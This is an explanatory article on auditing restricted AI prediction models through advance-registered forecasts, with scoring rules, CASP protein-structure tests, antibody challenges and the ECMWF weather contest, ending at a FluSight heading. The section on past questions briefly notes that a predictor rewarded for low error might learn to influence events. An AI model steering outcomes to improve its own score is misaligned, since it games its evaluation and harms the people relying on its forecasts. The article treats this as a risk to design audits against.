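# Auditing a Restricted AI Predictor by Registering Its Predictions in Advance

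## What it means to audit a predictor by its advance predictions

Some AI models take a statement and return a probability, between 0 and 1, that it is true. Anyone who can run such a model can check it by giving it a set of statements and comparing its probabilities with what happened. The public can't run a restricted model. One organisation, the custodian, keeps the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run a copy) and decides who may use it, because the model could be used to do harm or is too valuable to give away. People without access have to rely on the custodian's word that the probabilities are good.

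Outsiders can still test a restricted model if its custodian records the model's probabilities before the events happen. The custodian enters them in a registry, a dated record that nobody can change after entry. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can score the predictions with simple arithmetic. Weather services, earthquake scientists and clinical researchers have each used parts of this scheme for years, but nobody appears to have carried out all of it for a restricted scientific AI model.

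### A system whose case rests on its probabilities

LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor that takes a statement and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output is 0.05. LawZero wants researchers to use the Predictor on scientific hypotheses. It also wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail, which blocks another AI system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. Both uses fail if the probabilities are inaccurate. For example, a guardrail that assigns a 1% probability of harm to actions that cause harm 10% of the time will let a lot of harm through.

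Outsiders may not be able to test all of this. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, write that access "will need to be restricted and regulated", since people could misuse even a system that has no goals of its own. But they expect that a safe public interface is feasible. It would refuse questions about what an agent, such as an expert chemist, would do. It would also filter out questions whose answers are likely to cause serious harm, though outsiders might particularly want a track record on those questions.

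LawZero's contribution so far is an argument about training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define an honest predictor as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". They train the Predictor to match a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from a starting set of beliefs and a fixed body of data. The training objective is minimized only when the Predictor's answers equal that posterior. They argue that, with enough computation, the Predictor will almost never be confident in a statement unless its posterior probability is also high. For instance, it would rarely output more than 95% for a statement whose posterior probability is less than 90%.

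The proof of this takes a few lines because it assumes that training converges to the posterior on the questions people will actually put to the system. Whether a real training run does so has to be measured, and Bengio and colleagues leave that to future work. They also grant that the posterior can be wrong if the data are thin or the starting beliefs are bad. So the Predictor's probability can be wrong either because training fell short of the posterior or because the posterior was wrong. A predictor could be honest in LawZero's sense and still give 90% to things that happen 70% of the time. Comparing predictions with outcomes measures only the combined error, which is the error that affects users.

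LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with no absolute guarantee. Several of the tests that Bengio and colleagues propose check whether the Predictor's answers agree with one another, for example when someone paraphrases or translates the question. These tests are worth running, but a model can pass them and still be wrong about, say, the chance of rain in Montreal. The system was still in development in September 2026, when LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars of funding from Canada and Germany. No public record of its calibration seems to exist yet.

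### One prediction, from question to score

Suppose LawZero agreed to put the Montreal forecast on record. Four parties would have a job to do.

The question setter chooses what the model must predict and writes it so that somebody can settle it later. "It will rain in Montreal" is too vague because it doesn't specify the weather station or whether freezing rain or a trace counts. A usable version might be "The official daily record for Montréal's main airport shows at least 0.2 millimetres of rain, freezing rain included, for 1 January 2030." The question setter should not be the custodian, because a custodian who picks the questions can pick the ones its model is good at. The choice of questions also matters in LawZero's case because the accuracy argument of Bengio and colleagues covers the questions people will ask in deployment, taken as a whole, and they concede that a trained Predictor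 may be overconfident on rare ones. A pharmacologist would therefore learn very little from a record built from weather questions, so the setter has to draw questions that resemble the intended use.

The custodian, LawZero, runs the question and gets 0.05. The Predictor can answer directly from its network or average over a sample of explanatory statements that a companion model proposes, and the two methods may give different answers. The entry should therefore record the model version, the method, and any context supplied with the question, along with the number. Software around the Predictor can also withhold an answer and return "noprediction" when releasing the number looks too risky. The custodian should record these cases too, since it could otherwise hide failed predictions among the missing entries.

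The registry dates the entry and locks it. If the prediction is too sensitive to publish, the custodian can instead enter a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the prediction without revealing it.

On 2 January 2030 the resolver, who decides the outcome by the rule written in advance, looks up the airport's record. If it stayed dry, the outcome counts as 0, and the squared difference between forecast and outcome is 0.05², or 0.0025. If it had rained, the squared difference would have been 0.95², or 0.9025. Somebody should also score a baseline, which is a simple or public forecast of the same question. If rain had fallen on 15% of past New Year's Days (an invented figure), a forecast of 0.15 would have scored 0.0225 on the dry day. The model did better by 0.02, but one question provides almost no evidence, so the audit's value comes from scoring many.

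The resolver's decisions can change a predictor's score substantially. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a machine-learning paper, prints a table of forecasts with the odds and result for each. Some entries are clear. A 50% forecast that a certain model would reach at least 75% is listed as a miss because the model reached 73.96%. Another entry gives a 70% chance of scoring at least 0.97 at every problem length on CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relations. The table lists this forecast as a hit for the final build and adds that builds 1–3 missed. The penalty on a 70% forecast is 0.09 for a hit and 0.49 for a miss, so the choice of build changes it more than fivefold. The forecast may have been about the final build from the start, but readers could be surer of that if a rule had named the build and someone else had applied it.

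### Why past questions are weaker evidence

A prospective test uses predictions made before anyone could know the outcome. Testing the model retrospectively, on questions that already have answers, is much quicker, and developers routinely do this for good reason. But a model with no skill at prediction can pass a retrospective test more easily.

A correct answer may not show that a model can predict, because the answer may be in its training data. The answer can also leak indirectly. For example, an article that never mentions a drug trial may still be written on the assumption that the drug works.

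Tuning a method on old questions can also make it look more accurate than it is, and this is harder to notice. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of a method on ten old yes-or-no questions and keeps the best, but each version is only guessing, with a 50% chance of getting each question right. The chance that a given version gets eight or more right is 56 in 1,024, or about 5.5%. If the versions err independently, the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 67%. In that case, the developer would sincerely report at least 80% accuracy for a method with no skill.

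A partial solution is to test a model on events later than its training data. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, built a benchmark called PreScience in which a model forecasts the research that scientists will publish next. It covers about 100,000 papers from October 2023 to October 2025. Models may use papers from the first year and are tested on the second. Ai2 sees no risk of contamination because much of the material is newer than the training data of leading models. That is true for a model whose training stopped before the test year, but a model trained in 2026 may well have read the answers. Whoever runs the test also has the answers already. With a restricted model, outsiders would also have to trust the custodian about when training stopped. If a prediction is locked before the event is decided, they don't need to know that date.

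The design of Scientist AI gives a more specific reason to use prospective questions. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose among saved versions of the Predictor by their errors after deployment, because a capable system rewarded for low error in the world might learn to influence events. Training may use only measures computed on the fixed dataset, so every check that shapes the Predictor is retrospective. The framework also assumes that future events have the same underlying causes as past ones. A registry would test that assumption from outside, and developers could not use its scores to steer the training run under audit. Bengio and colleagues do allow later observations to be added to the dataset for a subsequent run. Once the answers to the old questions are in the dataset, the next version of the model needs new questions.

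### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Good probabilities have two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can be well calibrated by stating 30% every morning, but the forecasts won't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. The models in *SciPredict*, a test of predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, lacked both qualities. They were right about 20% of the time whatever confidence they stated, so their high confidence levels were far too high, and readers couldn't use stated confidence to tell which predictions were more likely to be right.

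The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures both qualities in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Stating 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

Squaring may look arbitrary, but it makes honesty the best policy. Let p be the stated probability and q the true one. The event happens with probability q and costs (1−p)²; it fails to happen with probability 1−q and costs p². So:

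Expected score = q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p−q)² + q(1−q)

The forecaster has no control over q(1−q). The other term is smallest, at zero, when p = q. A score is called a proper scoring rule if its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability. Many natural-looking scores are not proper, including the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If an event has a true probability of 70%, the average penalty under that score is 0.42 for a forecast of 70% but only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. A registry that used it would reward custodians for rounding their model's numbers up to certainty before entering them.

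The proof assumes that stating p does not change q, but some forecasts affect the outcome they predict. A published price forecast, for example, can move the market. The leftover term q(1−q) shrinks as q nears 0 or 1, so a forecaster who can push q towards either value scores better by doing so. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the game. Keeping entries sealed until the outcome is known removes most of this problem, provided that the custodian does not act on them.

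If the model makes ten predictions at 90% and seven come true, the seven hits add 0.01 each and the three misses add 0.81 each. The total is 2.5, which averages to a Brier score of 0.25. The model would have scored the same by stating 50% every time, so its overconfidence cancelled the benefit of being right more often than not.

The formula shows where the 0.25 comes from, with the observed frequency of 0.7 in place of q. Calibration error accounts for (0.9−0.7)², which is 0.04. The other 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves, which would remain for anyone who could not tell the ten questions apart. (A perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer hits out of ten about 7% of the time, so ten entries cannot convict anybody.)

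When a forecaster uses several different probabilities, discrimination enters as well. Allan Murphy, another American meteorologist, published the general version in 1973. Sort the predictions into groups that share a stated probability. Write N for the number of predictions, n for the number in a group, p for the group's stated probability, h for the fraction of the group that came true, and H for the fraction of the whole list that came true. Then, summing over groups:

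Brier score = Σ n(p−h)²/N − Σ n(h−H)²/N + H(1−H)

The terms are calibration error, discrimination (which Murphy called "resolution") and uncertainty. Discrimination is subtracted, so more of it lowers the score, and it grows as the groups' frequencies move further from the overall frequency.

In an invented example of twenty questions, the answer is yes for fourteen: nine of the ten in set A and five of the ten in set B. The uncertainty is 0.21 for every predictor. The last column gives the log score, another proper scoring rule.

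| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on everything | 0.040 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 90% on everything | 0.040 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 70% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 99% on set A, 80% on set B | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.219 | 0.693 |
| 90% on set A, 50% on set B | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.509 |

The forecaster that states 99% and 80% has a worse Brier score than the one that states 70% throughout, but most users should prefer the first. It separates the two sets of questions as well as the best forecaster in the table does. Its numbers are too high, but someone with access to the record can learn to read its 99% as 90% and its 80% as 50%. No relabelling can make a flat 70% separate the two sets. An auditor who published only the total score would hide this difference.

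The uncertainty term is also why a Brier score means little without a baseline, and why scores are comparable only on the same questions. If an event happens once in a hundred times, a forecaster who always states 1% scores about 0.01, far better than anything in the table, without distinguishing at all between the cases where the event happens and those where it doesn't.

### The log score and the confident miss

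The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. After a forecast of 90%, the score is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, if the event happens and −ln 0.1, or 2.303, if it doesn't. Lower is again better. The log score is proper too, because the expected score is −q ln p − (1−q) ln(1−p), and setting its slope with respect to p to zero gives p = q.

The two rules treat confident misses differently. The Brier score caps the penalty for any single prediction at 1, so a miss at 99% adds 0.980 and a miss at 99.99% adds only slightly more, 0.9998. Under the log score, the same two misses add 4.6 and 9.2, and a miss at 100% adds infinity. This is why predicting 90% on everything ties with predicting 50% on everything in the Brier column but does worse in the log column. Under the log score, one false prediction made with complete certainty can ruin an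 entire record, which some people consider a defect of the rule and others its main attraction. Bengio and colleagues keep the trained Predictor's outputs strictly between 0 and 1, so an infinite penalty should not arise for Scientist AI, though a very large one could.

Suppose a model used as a guardrail puts the risk of harm from a class of actions at one in ten thousand, when the true rate is one in a hundred. This error worsens the expected Brier score from 0.0099 to about 0.0100, or by 1%, and an auditor who watched only that score would probably miss it. The expected log score worsens from 0.056 to 0.092, or by about 65%. A registry that reports only Brier scores is therefore poorly suited to catching a model that calls dangerous things safe.

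## Closed protein-structure models judged on unpublished structures

Since 1994, structural biologists have tested predictors of protein structure on structures that were not yet public, and twice the most successful entrant was a model that nobody outside its developer could run. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional structure that largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is easy to find, but measuring the structure can take months or years of X-ray crystallography or similar laboratory work, so researchers would like to predict the structure from the sequence.

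Researchers used to test their structure-prediction methods mostly on structures that were already public. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that this risks biasing the predictions towards the known results, even when researchers are careful. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) avoids this problem by testing methods blind.

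### How CASP works

CASP runs every two years. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not published. CASP sends the amino-acid sequences to the competing groups, which return predicted structures by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. The custodian of a model doesn't choose the proteins or score the predictions.

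For CASP17, the latest round, CASP (2026) planned to release targets from the last week of April to 31 July 2026 and to end the season on 31 August. Under CASP's *Registration Instructions*, regular groups may combine software with human judgement and usually have two weeks for each target, while servers must run without human intervention and have 72 hours. Partway through the season, CASP counted 269 registered groups, 74 of them servers.

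Keeping the test blind depends on the experimenters, so CASP asks them to keep their data out of papers, preprints, databases and conference materials until the modelling phase is over, and to give it to CASP by 1 September. In return, they may co-author papers in the journal issue that reports the round.

CASP bars assessors from competing in the parts of the experiment they judge, and competitors may not contact them directly. The assessors also score the entries blind, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. They start from the criteria of earlier rounds but may add new ones. A criterion added after the predictions are submitted could favour one model, so CASP also applies the previous round's criteria where possible.

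The best-known score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Software lays the predicted structure over the measured one and, using one carbon atom per amino acid, calculates the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom. The score is the average of the four percentages. A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right, and a score above 90 means the remaining differences are about as large as the experimental errors.

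### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold and was the most successful participant. In that round, the average score of the best predictions for the hardest proteins rose above 60. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, recall that DeepMind published the full details only many months later, without code.

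In 2020, DeepMind returned with AlphaFold2. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, count 97 groups, 215 methods and more than 67,000 predictions in that round. Experimenters delivered 52 structures in time, which the assessors divided into 96 units for scoring. AlphaFold2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the targets, and another group beat it on only four. The trend line for the best predictions ended at about 85 even for the hardest proteins.

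CASP announced the results on 30 November 2020. John Moult, a computational biologist who co-founded CASP, told reporters that "in some sense the problem is solved", according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. Nobody outside DeepMind could run AlphaFold2 then, and DeepMind's account of its method at the conference fell short of what CASP expects from speakers. DeepMind published the full method and released code in July 2021, so for more than seven months the evidence for AlphaFold2 was largely its blind scores, which Moult and his fellow organisers had found convincing when the results were announced.

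The lead was so large that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, said at the time that he had therefore set a special challenge, a membrane protein from an archaeon (a type of single-celled organism), because his own team had failed for ten years to solve its structure. AlphaFold2's prediction let the team make sense of its X-ray data within half an hour. This is stronger evidence than a normal target provides, because nobody had a structure to leak. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also report that experimenters used predictions from the 2020 round to solve three difficult targets from their crystallographic data.

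The 2020 predictions were so accurate that when one disagreed with an experiment, the assessors had to ask whether the experiment was wrong. In earlier rounds, they could safely blame most disagreements on the prediction. For one 2020 target, whose structure came from nuclear magnetic resonance, the best predictions fitted the raw data better than the published structure did. In another case, a prediction helped experimenters correct an error in their own structure. A registry that treats every laboratory result as the truth will sometimes mark correct predictions as wrong, and will do so more often as the model improves.

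### AlphaFold 3 and the latest rounds

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024, while CASP16 was under way, and at first kept the model's weights confidential. Scientists can now download the weights for certain non-commercial uses at DeepMind's "sole discretion", according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. DeepMind restricted access for commercial reasons. Its head of AI science, Pushmeet Kohli, said the company had to balance access for scientists against drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs, a sister company.

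AlphaFold 3 is close to a restricted model, but outsiders could send it sequences through a public server. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* notes that the server's licence rules out commercial use. Many groups in CASP16 built their entries on AlphaFold 3, so outsiders put it through a blind test. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that the top groups did significantly better than AlphaFold 3 and its predecessor at their default settings, by improving the inputs, generating very large numbers of candidate structures and picking among them. An audit would have to fix such choices in advance to avoid testing the operator as well as the model.

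Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that deep learning, especially AlphaFold and its variants, dominates most areas of the field. Performance varies widely by target type, and CASP chose its 2026 categories largely from the areas where these methods failed.

| Type of target | State of prediction after CASP16 (2024) |
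|---|---|
| Single proteins | Groups missed no folds; details such as irregular regions remain hard |
| Protein complexes | Leading groups reached high accuracy on slightly more than half |
| Immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its target | A major failure area for deep learning |
| Proteins with a small drug-like molecule attached | Often short of experimental accuracy, especially where similar data are scarce |
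| RNA and DNA | Deep learning usually no better than older methods; both fail badly when no similar structure is known |

CASP17 also covers proteins that take several shapes and difficult single proteins, such as those from viruses or cell membranes. A custodian could truthfully say that its model had performed superbly in a blind test without mentioning that the test covered single proteins.

CASP scheduled the release of the CASP17 results to coincide with its conference in Rome, around 30 November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report for Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* ("Chinese team takes several first places in an international protein-structure contest"), that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, immune complexes and estimating other groups' accuracy on protein complexes. The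 team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their outputs. The information came from the supercomputer centre, and the report gives ranks without scores. The first place for immune complexes therefore doesn't show whether the team's predictions were accurate or only better than the other entries.

### Checking a model's confidence in its own structures

CASP requires groups to submit an error estimate for every atom along with the structure, so it tests confidence as well as accuracy. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* notes that predicted structures are far more useful when they come with confidence measures. For example, a chemist designing a drug needs to know which part of a structure to trust.

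The most familiar measure is AlphaFold's pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains how the underlying LDDT is calculated. The assessor takes the distances between a given amino acid and the atoms within 15 ångströms of it in the experimental structure, then calculates the percentage that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The LDDT is the average of the four percentages. If the prediction gets 50% of the distances right to within 0.5 ångströms, 70% to within 1, 90% to within 2 and all of them to within 4, the LDDT is 77.5. The pLDDT is AlphaFold's estimate of this number, made without using the experimental structure.

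An auditor can check these estimates much as one would check probabilities. The estimates are calibrated if amino acids with a pLDDT of about 80 have an average LDDT of about 80, and likewise at other levels. They discriminate if amino acids with a higher pLDDT tend to have a higher LDDT.

A pLDDT of 80 is an estimate of a score, not an 80% chance of being right, and it doesn't indicate how far off the estimate might be. Two amino acids can both have a pLDDT of 70 even if the first is certain to score 70 and the second is equally likely to score 50 or 90. A chemist who needs a score of at least 80 has no chance with the first and an even chance with the second. A registry could avoid this problem by asking for the probability that a specified region will score at least 80. The outcome is either yes or no, so the prediction can receive a Brier score.

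An auditor can also easily overstate the amount of data. A protein with 300 amino acids gives 300 comparisons, but if the model gets the fold wrong, most of them will be wrong together. An auditor who treated them as 300 independent tests would be far too sure of the result.

CASP now calls the accuracy estimates that builders provide for protein structures "consistently reliable", and the evidence for this comes from several rounds. In 2020, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, AlphaFold2's estimates of its own errors scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of its less accurate estimates were for targets whose experimental structures were in doubt. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 estimated confidence better than AlphaFold2.

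This is good evidence, though the 0.91 would be more informative with a baseline for comparison. If almost all of a model's atoms are in the right place, labelling every atom "small error" would score well too. The finding also covers only proteins. CASP17 is the first round to assess builders' estimates for RNA, DNA and proteins with small molecules attached, for which the structures themselves are often poor.

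Third-party estimates have a worse record. During the pandemic, CASP groups predicted the structures of ten proteins from the virus that causes Covid-19, at a time when no experimental structures of them existed. Separate methods for picking out the best predictions disagreed widely. When experimenters later solved two of the ten structures, AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate, but only one selection method had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and for only one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that methods relying on consensus failed because AlphaFold's structures were so different from everyone else's. Outsiders who judge a restricted model by whether its answers look plausible could likewise mark down the best predictor because it disagrees with the others.

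A further weakness is ranking candidate structures, which *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* lists as a persistent problem for most groups. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* finds that every method tested had trouble identifying the correct structures among those it generated. This weakness seems to conflict with CASP's verdict, but both can be true. A model may correctly rate one protein as harder than another, or a loose end of the chain as less certain than the core, and still be unable to tell which of its thousand attempts at the same antibody is right. Picking the right attempt requires much finer discrimination, and an average over all targets can hide a failure to do it.

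### Where a blind contest falls short of an audit

Participation in CASP is voluntary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes an internal research model that matched or outperformed specialised models on many protein-design tasks. OpenAI ran the computational comparisons itself and, to its credit, acknowledges that its models remain weak at predicting a complete protein structure. Outsiders can't check its other claims about the internal model, and CASP can't require OpenAI to submit it. An audit that let the custodian decide when to take part would mostly test models that had already done well in private.

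The choice of targets is a subtler problem. CASP depends on what experimenters happen to be working on, and has obtained about 1,300 targets in sixteen rounds, or roughly 80 per round. It now also filters them by difficulty, using the rule of thumb that a protein AlphaFold 3 models well is probably too easy, and "if it struggles, we want it". This filter suits a contest that aims to advance the field, but it could badly bias an audit of AlphaFold 3 by favoring proteins the model predicts poorly.

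Suppose a model predicts 100 structures with 90% confidence in each, and 90 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose the experimenters, who already have the finished structures, submit only the ten that the model got wrong. The record will show ten predictions made with 90% confidence, all of them wrong. Selecting targets on which the model's confidence is low would not cause this distortion, because the selection would not use the answers. A question setter may therefore choose hard questions, but has to choose them before anyone compares the model's predictions with the results.

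AlphaFold2's scores in CASP in 2020 may also reflect human help, because DeepMind entered it only as a regular group, not as a server. Its researchers had up to three weeks to work with the network and may have done better than it could alone. The server class is a better template for auditing a restricted model. CASP's computer sends the sequence to the group's machine and collects the answer, so the custodian can keep the weights private but can't adjust the predictions by hand.

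Even then, CASP receives only the structure. It can't insist on seeing code, and it has no proof of which version of a system produced an entry or whether customers will get the same one. It takes precautions against groups that enter many times and advertise their best result. Anyone who wants to register several groups must explain why, and CASP may disqualify entries that don't differ in substance. Groups can also submit up to five structures per target, marking one as their first choice. In CASP16, the leading groups' advantage on protein complexes shrank when assessors counted only the first choice. A registry should also count only the first choice, since a user who needs an answer can't wait to find out which of the five was best.

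CASP's independence also matters because its assessors have so much discretion. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development, sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. A forum post by boboviz (2025) quotes the news outlet STAT as reporting that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to support CASP for about a year. The post is a weak source, and nothing suggests that either connection has affected a score. But the custodian of a model under audit should not pay the auditor, even indirectly.

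### Making new measurements for the test

CASP depends on structures that researchers were already solving for other reasons, but the organisers of a blind test can also commission the laboratory work themselves. *AIntibody* (Erasmus, Spector and colleagues, 2024, *Nature Biotechnology*) sets out a challenge of this kind, in which teams design antibodies on a computer and experiments show how well the designs work.

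Aureka (2026), a company that won one of the challenge's three tasks, says in a press release that 29 organisations took part and that the organisers tested 511 antibodies. Teams had 14 days for each task. The organisers then produced every antibody under the same conditions and measured how tightly it bound its target, and no team saw any results until the competition closed. The target was a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19. It is one of the most heavily studied proteins in the world, so the teams' models had probably been trained on a lot of related data, but they could not have been trained on measurements of the new antibodies because the organisers had not yet taken those measurements.

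A smaller competition used a similar idea to test whether models could predict properties that make an antibody practical as a drug, such as its stability when heated. van Niekerk, Moller and colleagues, in *Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes*, report that teams could train on public data for 246 antibodies, then had to predict the results for 80 more, which the organisers held back. They describe "limited model performance" in the title.

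Making new measurements costs more than using other researchers' results, but it lets the question setter choose targets that resemble the model's intended use. It would also make it easy to test predicted probabilities. In AIntibody's main design task, each team could submit up to ten antibodies. If the organisers had also asked for the probability that each one would bind more tightly than a stated threshold, the same laboratory work would have produced a calibration record for every team at almost no extra cost.

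## Weekly weather and epidemic forecasts

CASP collects about 80 proteins every two years, but weather and epidemics produce outcomes every week. Forecasters in both fields already state probabilities, so public schemes can score a model thousands of times in a few months. These fields have also prompted a series of theorems showing that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the events being forecast.

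### The AI Weather Quest

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, has run the AI Weather Quest since 2025. Teams forecast the weather three and four weeks ahead, a range at which even the best models barely beat historical averages. Under ECMWF's *Terms and Conditions for the AI Weather Quest* (2026), entrants submit only their forecasts and don't have to share their models, so the custodian of a restricted model could submit forecasts without releasing it.

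Each round starts on a Thursday. ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts* gives the dates for the round of 12 November 2026. Models may use only data stamped 00:00 UTC that day or earlier, and teams must upload by the end of Sunday 15 November. The forecasts cover 30 November to 6 December (days 19–25) and 7 to 13 December (days 26–32), and ECMWF publishes the scores on 18 December. In the first year, ECMWF released the forecasts only after each 13-week period. It now releases them as soon as submissions close, so anyone can check that an entry existed before the weather it predicts.

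The main variables are temperature, sea-level pressure and precipitation, at points 1.5 degrees apart across the globe. For each point, ECMWF divides the past 20 years of weather at that time of year into five equally common ranges, or quintiles, and the team assigns a probability to each quintile. If 85 of a model's 100 simulations fall in the second-warmest quintile and 15 in the warmest, the team enters 0, 0, 0, 0.85 and 0.15.

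The baseline is climatology, which gives every quintile 20%. ECMWF compares each forecast with it using the ranked probability skill score (RPSS):

RPSS = 1 − Σ(Y − O)² / Σ(P − O)²

The sums run over the four boundaries between quintiles. At each boundary, Y is the forecast probability that the outcome falls below it, P is climatology's probability (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8), and O is 1 if the outcome fell below it and 0 otherwise. The top sum is therefore four Brier scores added together. A perfect forecast scores 1, and climatology scores 0.

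If the week turns out to be in the second-warmest quintile, the forecast above has an error of 0.0225 against climatology's 0.60, so its RPSS is 0.96. If the week is in the warmest quintile, the errors are 0.7225 and 1.20, and the RPSS is still 0.40. If it is in the coldest quintile, the RPSS is −1.52. The score penalises a near miss much less than a complete one. For a whole period, ECMWF adds up the errors over all points and weeks, weighted by area, before dividing the forecast's total by climatology's.

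A forecaster can beat this baseline just by knowing that the world is warming. Suppose the five quintiles, from coldest to warmest, now occur 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the time (invented figures, and the real shift may be smaller). A forecaster who enters those five numbers every week will score about 0.08 on average, despite knowing nothing about any particular week. *S2S-JEPA* (2026), which describes another AI model for this range, removes the linear trend from temperatures before scoring so that warming doesn't count as skill. An auditor should do the same, or add a baseline that includes the trend.

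### Results of the Quest

From December 2025 to February 2026, 37 teams took part and 18 qualified for the ranking averaged over all three variables. Seven of the 18 beat climatology, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026). The table compares ECMWF's physics-based model with the entry from Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center, who came second for days 19–25 and third for days 26–32.

| RPSS | Lu Peng, days 19–25 | ECMWF, days 19–25 | Lu Peng, days 26–32 | ECMWF, days 26–32 |
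|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Precipitation | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

An RPSS of 0.06 means that the forecast's error was 6% lower than climatology's, so all of these margins are small. Lu Peng's simple method takes ECMWF's forecasts, subtracts their average temperature and pressure errors over the last few weeks, and blends the result with the standard version.

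MicroDuet, which also corrects ECMWF's forecasts but does so with machine learning, won both of the first two periods at both lead times. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 0.06–0.07 for precipitation in the first period, when the models of all six national and international forecasting centres did worse than climatology. Judah Cohen, a member of the team, told CBS News that "the accuracy is modest" (*MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts*).

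AI models that don't start from a physics-based forecast have done less well. In *The AI Weather Quest*, Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) find that the best of them significantly beat ECMWF's physics-based model only for precipitation. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) report in *AIFS-SUBS* that ECMWF's own AI entry performed about as well as the physics-based model over 29 weeks. They had also tested the AI model on 2007–2011, but it was trained on the years before and after, so it could have picked up information about the climate of the missing years. They describe the live forecasts as the genuine test of how well the model predicts the future, but warn that six months is a short period.

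More models beat climatology as the year went on. Talib and colleagues first took this as a sign that teams were improving their systems. When a member of the advisory board asked about it in August 2026, ECMWF separated the established models from the new entrants. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes much of the increase to the new entrants, because the number of established models with positive scores stayed fairly stable. An auditor therefore has to track a model individually to know whether it has improved.

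Later results are harder to interpret. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers who presented for March to May 2026. MicroDuet's team is not listed, but the board had earlier asked for more variety among presenters. Envision (2026), a Chinese energy-technology company, claims that its Tianji model ranked first on every measure for days 19–25 in the latest edition. Its press release gives no scores and doesn't mention days 26–32.

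ECMWF sets the Quest's questions, produces the data that decide the outcomes, computes the scores and enters its own models. The outcome data come from a reanalysis, which combines observations with an older version of ECMWF's weather model. Two members of the winning team have sat on the advisory board, and one of the ECMWF scientists who run the Quest co-wrote the team's paper. Nothing suggests that any of this changed a score. ECMWF publishes the forecasts and the scoring scripts, so outsiders can recompute the results, although some entrants reported difficulty reproducing the official data.

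### FluSight and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

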